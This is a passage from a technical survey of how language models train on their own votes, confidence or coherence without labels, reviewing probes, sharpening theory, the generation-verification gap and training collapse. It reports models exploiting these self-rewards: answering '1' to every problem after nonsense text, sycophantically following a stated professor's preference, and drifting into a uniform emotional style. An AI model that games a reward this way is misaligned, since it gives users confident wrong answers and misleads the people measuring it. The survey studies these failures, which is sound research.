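A model's labels can follow prominent features other than truth. The researchers gave the model one right and one wrong solution to a GSM8K problem, and added a line saying that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing one solution's tense usually lowered it by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

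**Unbalanced data.** In a second test, the model had to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance did not always hurt. On GSM8K, CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers, but clearly worse when every solution was right.

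The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if the opinions all get middling scores. Every method without labels for this task stayed below 60%, including some that did well on the mathematics.

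Chatbot logs are likely to combine all these conditions. Replies differ more visibly in tone and length than in correctness, most short pieces of code may be fine, and questions such as whether to leave a job have no single answer. Comparing replies in pairs removes the imbalance, because exactly one of "A is better" and "B is better" can be true. But the model has to pick one even when the replies are equally good, and a feature that only one reply has can still mislead it.

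Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines the predictions of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them track truth. The other adds the easy labelled examples to the unlabelled training. Only some of the combined probes resisted political leaning, and neither remedy worked reliably across the tests. The researchers acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is artificial, and that some methods simply learned to tell the two apart. They also left out methods that fine-tune the model, as ICM does in its main experiments. Their results therefore give strong reason to doubt ICM under these conditions, but they don't measure how well it performs.

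### Coherence as regularisation

Why should coherent labels be true at all? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together, adding one answer at a time:

$$\chi(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

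In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. Each alternative to mayonnaise therefore has 35%, so mayonnaise isn't the most popular sauce for either food. But "mayonnaise on both" is the most probable pair, at 30% against 17.5% for any other, so it is the most coherent answer.

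ICM's objective differs slightly, because it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. If only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both foods and nobody used it on just one, the pair would have low coherence under Qiu and colleagues' definition. ICM would still give it a perfect score, because each answer predicts the other with certainty. ICM therefore doesn't penalize a set of beliefs for being rare if the beliefs strongly predict each other. Qiu and colleagues' definition does, but only at the first few answers, so the penalty would count for little over thousands of questions.

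The theory treats coherence as a form of regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its labelled examples in an overly complicated way. The number $-\chi(a)$ is roughly how many bits it takes to write down the answers for someone who has the same model. Suppose a trainer has $N$ labelled questions drawn at random. With probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most:

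$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(a) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 15 percentage points for answers that take 20 bits and 32 points for answers that take 100. Answers that take 1,000 bits could be off by any amount. Qiu and colleagues show that, among penalties of this type, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model that most closely approximates the process that generated the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available.

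This result is weaker than it may sound, because it maximises only a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases. The authors stress that another penalty could do better in practice, but they did not run that comparison. The guarantee also depends on labelled examples, which ICM does not have. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already contains the information from its training text. They conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that maximising coherence alone can therefore amount to the same thing.

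One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining text and so get low probability. They require the true set of answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model, which is possible even if the model gets many individual questions wrong. Where this condition fails, they accept that the search may end in a coherent falsehood. The condition looks too weak for training without any labels, because the search looks for the most coherent set, and a set based on a popular misconception can be more coherent than the true one even when the true one is more coherent than average.

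The experiments are small. Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K questions, each time with some of its other answers in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from about 30% to 40% on separate questions. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and usually came about halfway through. Much of the gain was often lost by the end, and a trainer without labels would not know when to stop.

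In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional messages, such as one from someone who had just lost their job. After 2,048 rounds of making the answers more coherent with each other, the science answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones, and the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The answers had become more alike in tone, which has nothing to do with whether they were correct. The researchers say they picked a set-up that showed the effect clearly.

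## Why training on one's own outputs can help

A model that trains on its own votes, confidence or grades receives no answers from outside, and yet its accuracy often rises. A sceptic could argue that this is impossible:

1. The training signal comes from the model.
2. A signal that comes from the model contains no information about the truth that the model lacks.
3. Training on it therefore cannot make the model more accurate.

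The first premise is nearly true. Nobody supplies answers to the training questions, but people still choose the questions and write the program that extracts the model's answers, so a little outside information gets in.

The second premise follows from a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let $T$ be the true answers, $M$ the model, and $S$ a signal computed from the model alone. With $I$ for the amount of information that one thing carries about another:

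$$I(T; S) \leq I(T; M)$$

No voting scheme can get around this. But the conclusion assumes that the model already uses all the information it has. In the restaurant example, nine of 16 samples ended in the right answer, so a single answer was right about 56% of the time. If the model always gave its most common answer, it would be right every time on that question, without any outside information.

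### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of change sharpening. It covers any process that moves a model's probability towards responses that the model rates more highly. The rating, or self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$, depends only on the starting model. It could be the probability of a response, its answer's share of the vote, or a grade from the model. A fully sharpened model would always give the top-rated response:

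$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

The theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log probability of the whole response. A model can easily compute this for a given response, but finding the most probable response is much harder. Suppose a solution starts with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "First", the model chooses equally among ten continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After "Let", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. Picking the most probable token at each step leads to "First" and a 6% response. The model's probabilities already determine which response is most probable, but finding it takes a search. Training can do this search once and store the result. It only needs to raise the probability of that response above 50%, because picking the most probable token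 at each step is then certain to produce it.

How much searching this takes depends on how rare the best response is at the start. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the best response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Sampling many responses and fine-tuning on the most probable one comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can need fewer samples, but only under further assumptions about the model. The coefficient can be huge for long text. If the best response is a 200-token function with a probability of 0.00004, the coefficient is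 25,000.

The theory doesn't show that the top-rated response is correct, so that has to be tested. Huang, Block and colleagues had seven models write up to 50 responses to each question in six question sets, and kept the most probable response. This was more accurate than a single random sample for every model on every task. It was also more accurate than picking the most probable token at each step on at least one task for every model, but not on all of them. Choosing from more responses sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most probable responses were too short to include any reasoning.

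They then fine-tuned two models on the responses they kept. Relative to its starting level, accuracy on MATH rose by 19% for Phi3.5-Mini and 9% for Mistral-7B. Phi3.5-Mini also improved by 12% on logic puzzles but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

### The generation-verification gap

Sharpening raises accuracy only if the model's ratings favour correct responses. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this condition into a number. If $J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$, and $f_w$ is the same model after filtering or reweighting its responses by its own verdicts, the generation-verification gap is:

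$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets 40 right. It then judges its own answers, accepting 32 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 56 accepted answers, 57.1% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 17.1 points. If the model had accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would teach it nothing about correctness. Song and colleagues also compute a relative gap, which divides the gap by the percentage of all answers that were wrong. In this example, it is 17.1 divided by 60, or 29%.

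The study measured the gap in pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models, using 128 responses per question. Very small models mostly had no gap on mathematics. With some ways of prompting the model to judge responses, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When different models wrote and judged the responses, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

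The gap depends heavily on the task. On factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, but its gap was under a third of a percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, the same model solved 9% and had a gap of 17 points. Qwen-2 7B solved 2% and had no gap, apparently because it lacked the reasoning needed even to check a grid.

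When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size they tried. In the first round, the accuracy of two of the smaller models rose by more than the gap. They traced the excess to answers that now followed the required format, not to better mathematics.

### What repeated voting does to one question

For majority votes, He and colleagues work out the effect of each round exactly. Let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. Only these earn a reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies their total by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves everything else at $1-p$. Dividing by the new sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

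$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each full round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table starts at $p = 0.4$ with $\beta = 1$. In the last column the majority answer is wrong, and the right answer starts at 35%.

| Round | Probability of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
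|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.6% |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the majority answer is right on most questions, training raises average accuracy even though it makes the model worse on the rest.

He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and $p$ rises at every update. In the limit, the policy gives only responses that end in the original majority answer, in their original proportions. They report that each round multiplies the distance between $p$ and 1 by $e^{-1/\beta}$.

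As stated, the second assumption is too weak, because a probability can keep rising without reaching 1. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on never passes 0.5. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's best policy, which is enough if the majority stays the same. The rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ also requires every update to cover the full distance, and even then it holds only in the limit. In the table, the first round leaves 59% of the distance to 1 and the fifth leaves 37%, which is close to $e^{-1}$.

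The derivation also replaces the reference model with the latest model in every round. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, $p$ could never pass 64.4% in this example. The choice of reference makes little difference in practice, because trainers often use a very small penalty or none. With $\beta$ at 0.005, a value He and colleagues tried, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about $7 \times 10^{86}$.

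We can be less sure that the majority answer will stay the same. He et al. trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answer never changed, and after 50 updates its probability was between 98.5% and 99.8%. But their usual training takes only eight samples per question, and with so few samples, an answer with a probability of 40% can easily get fewer votes than one with 35%. Ordinary training also mixes many questions, and what the model learns from some can change its most common answer to another.

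If training on a question affected only that question, accuracy could rise only to the share of questions on which the original model's most common answer was right. Real training can exceed that limit. He et al. report that a vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 68.1% for single answers after TTRL, which trains on repeated votes. They say the test was AIME 2024, but Zuo et al. reported the 68.1% figure for AMC.

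### Wrong votes in a large batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the whole batch. Each update sums the gradients from many prompts and applies the result to shared parameters, so every prompt affects the model's answers to all the others. In batches of 64 to 128, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In batches of eight, the share was 3% to 30%, so the argument applies only to large batches.

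If the coat question is one of 128, its wrong pseudo-label of 200 dollars hardly affects the model's answer to it, because the other 127 questions determine nearly all of the change in that answer. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts where the model also gave some right answers. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these prompts.

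The wrong labels could still do harm together. To see when they would, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the update that true answers would have produced from the same responses, $G_{\text{gold}}$:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = c\, G_{\text{gold}} + E$$

The number $c$ changes only the length of the step, while $E$, which is at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$, changes its direction. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ prompts have a wrong majority, the size of $E$ relative to $G_{\text{gold}}$ is $R$, where:

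$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

$s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one prompt's error and one prompt's gold gradient. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors on different prompts point in the same direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the gold gradients. An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

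In the formula, gradients add up like steps. A hundred steps in unrelated directions typically end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred in the same direction end a hundred steps away. A larger batch therefore reduces the relative effect of unrelated errors much more than that of errors that share a direction. Suppose 40% of the majorities are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.26 with 256 prompts and 0.07 with 4,096. If they are as aligned as the gold gradients, $R$ is 0.45 with 256 prompts and still 0.40 with 4,096.

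### Measuring the errors

Wilson and colleagues compared gradients on five models using the cosine between two updates, which is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Two gold updates from different prompts also differ, so the researchers split the prompts into halves and used the cosine between the two halves' gold updates as the benchmark. The last column estimates what the cosine between vote and gold updates would be with unlimited prompts. Sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.

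| Model | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Estimate for unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The votes gave almost the same direction as the true answers on all five models, although the Llama estimates are uncertain by about 0.07 either way. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were no more aligned than gradients from a random reward, and at least 25 times less aligned than gradients from the true answers.

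The comparison leaves out prompts where every response gets the same gold reward, because the gold update is then zero. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 prompts, and the reported figures imply that the model got no right answers on any of them. Voting still trains the model on these prompts, always towards a wrong answer. Including them left the estimated direction nearly unchanged, at 0.985, but raised $R$ from 0.43 to 0.75.

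Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted gold labels. If each reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its average becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)G_{\text{gold}}$, where $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the expected update with uncorrupted labels. Random flips of 30% should therefore shorten the update to 40% of its length without changing its direction. In a second version, they flipped about the same share of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They did this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

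| Share of labels flipped | Cosine with gold, random flips | Cosine with gold, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 30% of the labels flipped by length, training would push the model slightly away from the right answers. Other rewards that favour one kind of response on every prompt also scored below 1. On this model, self-certainty scored 0.902 (0.969 after controlling for length) and a learned reward model scored 0.982.

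So the coat question is harmless only if the model's mistake on it is unusual. A model that misunderstands successive percentage changes would make related mistakes on interest, discounts and population growth, and these would add up. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where misconceptions are widespread. They tested only mathematics, where wrong answers may be unusually scattered. In ordinary conversation, wrong opinions, flattery and stock phrases seem much more likely to push the model in the same direction.

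Similar updates did not produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with gold labels, using the same prompts in the same order. They measured accuracy on MATH-500 by taking a vote over 64 samples. After 20 steps, it had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% in the model trained with votes and to 84.5% in the one trained with gold labels. In a separate comparison after 10 steps, doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap. Small errors may build up over many updates, and over the nine steps they measured, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

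Voting repaired some mistakes on new problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems, and after 20 training steps it was right on 13 of them. Of the 68 problems where the majority was originally right, 3 became wrong. The training never used these problems, so the improvement must have come through the shared parameters. Similarly, when He et al. trained on single problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, two other problems went from wrong to right.

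The pseudo-labels also had to come from the latest model. When Wilson and colleagues took them from a frozen copy of the original model, the labels were nearly as accurate, with a correct majority answer on 33% of prompts instead of 35%. But the update's component in the direction of the gold-label update was only 63% as long as the gold-label update itself, compared with 98% when the labels came from the latest model.

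### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some gains don't depend on the reward containing any information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some that should have been useless. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
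| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Voting looks nearly as good as true labels here, but a random reward produces almost three quarters of the same gain. Reporting only the gain from voting would therefore greatly overstate how much the model learned from the votes. The effect also depends on the model. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on AIME 2025.

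A random reward should not push the model in any particular direction, because each response's training score then averages zero. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set ratio. If the limit is a rise of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 85% never reaches its limit because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random updates can favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math apparently tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. Wilson and colleagues measured at a point where clipping has no effect, so their results neither support nor contradict this explanation.

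Another possibility is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Training could then raise scores by making memorised solutions easier to retrieve. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on MATH-500 and again found that random rewards and wrong majority answers helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

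Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, the standard formatting for conversations, made the untrained Qwen models much less accurate. Training under that template can recover ability that the models would have shown from the start with a different prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised results and found similar discrepancies.

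Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes a competing account in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and strong models from other families also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy. It also rejects the claim of contamination, because its training problems don't appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument assumes the list is complete, and it concerns the training problems rather than the test problems.

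*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one test, the prompts for an OLMo-2 model were random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a math problem. The two versions led to sharply different accuracy, although neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from. A few words in the prompt can apparently bring out a useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

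Pretraining seems to determine how much ability this kind of training can bring out. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its reward levelled off, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8. Eight answers contain very little information, so most of the Qwen model's gain must have come from ability it already had. At the same point in training, a run with 2,048 problems was hardly ahead.

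Rahman and colleagues also trained on wrong labels. Llama did worse on new mathematics problems once half the labels were wrong, although its training reward rose much as before. This suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers. Qwen did worse in the same way on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Further pretraining on mathematics, followed by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, allowed a Llama model to improve in settings where it had previously failed.

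### Whether more problems become solvable

Self-training could let a model solve problems that were out of reach, or it could make solutions more likely that the model would already have found in enough attempts. Most of the evidence favours the second. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of solving a problem is:

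$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

In an invented case with two questions, training makes the model more reliable on one and almost removes the right answer to the other.

| | Success rate on question A | Success rate on question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

Song and colleagues found that over repeated rounds of self-training on both GSM8K and MATH, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. They suggest that the model filters out rare correct answers because it fails to identify them as correct.

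Huang, Block and colleagues found that, before training on their own outputs, nearly all the models gave a right answer at least once in 50 samples on most questions. Several of the tasks were multiple-choice or true/false, where 50 guesses would almost always include the right answer, but the result also held for mathematics.

He and colleagues disagree. They argue that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems, citing as evidence that the trained model's single answers are more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples. This shows that the trained model correctly answers some questions where the right answer was not originally the most common one, but not that the right answer was missing from the 1,024 samples. Showing that would require comparing the trained model with the original's pass@1024.

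Gold labels may not do much to widen the range of problems a model can solve either. Wilson and colleagues cite work by Yue and others (2025) suggesting that reinforcement learning with correct answers may mostly sharpen what a model can already do. In their own runs, after ten steps on the hardest MATH-500 problems, pass@64 averaged 86.2% when training used votes and 85.5% when it used gold labels, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. When each model's answer was instead chosen by a vote over 64 samples, training with gold labels gave 59.0% accuracy and training with votes gave 54.1%. Over this short run, then, the advantage of gold labels was that they made right answers more common.

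Whether a solution counts as new or as one the model could already produce depends on how many attempts a user can make. Training on easier problems can raise the success rate on a hard one because the model uses the same parameters for both. If the rate rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model could already produce the solution before training, but nobody would have found it. Tests with 64 or even 1,024 samples cannot distinguish such gains from solutions that are entirely new.

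## How wrong labels reinforce themselves

Early in training, the wrong votes in a large batch can mostly cancel out. They stop cancelling once the model's mistakes become more alike, which training on votes can cause because it rewards agreement even on wrong answers.

The correct answer to the coat question is 192 dollars, and 200 is the tempting mistake. The table shows four invented stages of training, with 16 samples at each stage. As before, each score is the response's reward minus the average reward of the other 15.

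| Samples answering 200 | Samples answering 192 | Score for each 200 | Score for each 192 | Score for each 192 with an answer key | Correct rewards out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | +0.60 | −0.47 | +0.73 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | +0.27 | −0.80 | +0.93 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 | +0.07 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

At the first stage, 200 wins the vote and is rewarded, so the model gives it more often and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The rarer the right answer gets, the more heavily training penalises it when it appears. Once all 16 samples agree, every score is zero and training on the question no longer changes the model. The mistake then stays unless training on other questions removes it.

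This is the same confirmation bias seen in classifiers. The "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues found don't last because they depend on wrong answers being scattered, and in the last column the wrong answers have all become the same.

### Training collapse

When this happens across much of a training set, true accuracy falls while the self-generated reward keeps rising. This is called training collapse. In ordinary overfitting, a model keeps improving on its training questions but gets worse on new ones. A collapsed model gets the training questions wrong too. More training data usually reduces overfitting, but it can make training collapse more likely.

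Model collapse is the loss of variety and rare cases over generations of models, each trained on its predecessors' output. It doesn't require a reward. Training collapse can happen to a single model within a few hundred updates.

### From parity with gold labels to a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and continued training after accuracy had peaked. At each update, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems, and every response that matched the most common answer to its problem earned a reward of 1. For comparison, they ran the same training with an answer key.

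They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition mathematics website. They measured the average accuracy of single answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which the model trained on.

At first, training with votes raised accuracy about as fast as training with the answer key on all three sets. Accuracy with votes peaked at roughly double the starting model's. On MATH and the older AIME problems, that peak matched the best result from training with the answer key.

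On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached. Then it fell sharply, while the model trained with the answer key kept improving slowly. One pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 updates at 16 problems per update, so the model peaked before it had seen every problem once, and repeated practice can't explain the fall. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

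As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply. After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model answered 1 to every problem. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. Before training, the model had begun a sensible solution, which would have led to 8. Afterwards, it wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before these answers as essentially random. The model's wording had thus become very unpredictable while its answers were completely consistent, so a reward for low entropy would have penalised the responses that won the votes.

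They call this model collapse, although it involved only one model. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the older AIME problems.

### Why a constant answer earns the most

Zhang, Yao and colleagues had warned that a model could win every vote by answering "0" to everything. The reward formula explains why this works. Let $q(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model's response to problem $x$ ends in answer $a$. With many samples, the vote picks the most probable answer, and the average reward is:

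$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \, q(a \mid x)\right]$$

The average reward is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the model always gives the same answer to the same problem. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a model that answers "1" to every problem gets 1.00, while a model that solves every problem in 70% of its attempts gets only 0.70, even though the right answer wins every vote.

Consistently right answers would also score 1.00, but the model would have to solve every problem every time. Giving the same answer to every problem takes one simple rule, which also works on problems the model has never seen. Memorised answers don't help with new problems, which are all that most batches contain in the first pass through a large training set. Every problem also pushes the model towards the same rule, so averaging over a large batch doesn't cancel the effect.

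Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty with $\beta$ of only 0.001. If the starting model answers 1 to some problem in 1% of its attempts, always answering 1 requires a divergence of at least log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty could therefore be less than 0.005, while the reward might rise by several tenths. The penalty for the nonsense text would be larger, but the reward itself doesn't depend on what comes before the final answer.

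### Five rewards and three patterns of failure

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority votes and with four confidence rewards, tuning each separately. They found three patterns of failure. Sequence probability led to overly brief answers, and the two entropy rewards led to repetition. With majority votes or self-certainty, accuracy fell slowly, and neither run collapsed within the first pass through the data.

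They also varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses per problem, the amount of data in each update and the strength of the KL penalty. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

Which reward stays stable longest depends on the model and the settings. Self-certainty was among the two most stable rewards in these experiments, but it led to collapse in every case that Rahman and colleagues tried. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, it collapsed after about 200 updates with self-certainty but remained stable with majority votes.

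### One problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500 for 100 rounds, with sequence-level entropy as the reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next token.

In 22 cases, training didn't change whether this answer was correct and only made the model more confident. Two answers went from wrong to right, on problems where the response with the highest reward was usually correct. One answer went from right to wrong, on a problem where the highest reward kept switching between right and wrong responses.

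Training on a single problem mostly strengthened the answer the model already favoured. These tests used a confidence reward and one small model, so the share of answers that change could differ if the reward were based on votes.

### Why small training sets are more stable

He and colleagues next trained on random subsets of DAPO with majority votes, giving each subset the same 600 updates. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

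Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few dozen problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. The model trained on 512 problems ended up about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. The explanation also fits the argument about constant answers, because once a model has memorised one answer for each of 32 problems, all its samples agree and it gains nothing more by learning a general rule.

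A harsher test used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels were right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose without collapsing.

Wang and colleagues, whose method makes training more cautious when a vote could easily have gone another way, report a much worse result on a set of similar size. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the share of samples that agreed with the majority climbed towards 100%, but almost none of the majority answers were right, and accuracy fell to zero.

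The two results are compatible because they measure accuracy on different problems. Wang and colleagues tested the model on the 30 problems it had trained on, while He and colleagues tested it on problems outside the training set. Training on a small set can preserve a model's general ability and still leave it with wrong answers to the training problems. In test-time training, the training problems are the ones the trainer wants answered.

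Wang and colleagues compared four methods on five models and six sets of test questions, with a fixed amount of training for each set. They report the final accuracy instead of the highest accuracy reached during training, which is a fair test because someone training without labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

| Method | Runs that collapsed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| RENT (token-level entropy) | 11 |
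| TTRL (majority vote) | 3 |
| Co-Reward (votes on two wordings) | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 2 |

Eight of these 19 collapses came from two models on AIME 2025, where all four methods failed on both. Both models started with accuracy below 1%, so the right answer rarely appeared among the samples and had little chance of winning a vote. The table also understates the damage. The researchers didn't count it as a collapse when TTRL cut Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%.

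### Harder questions and weaker models

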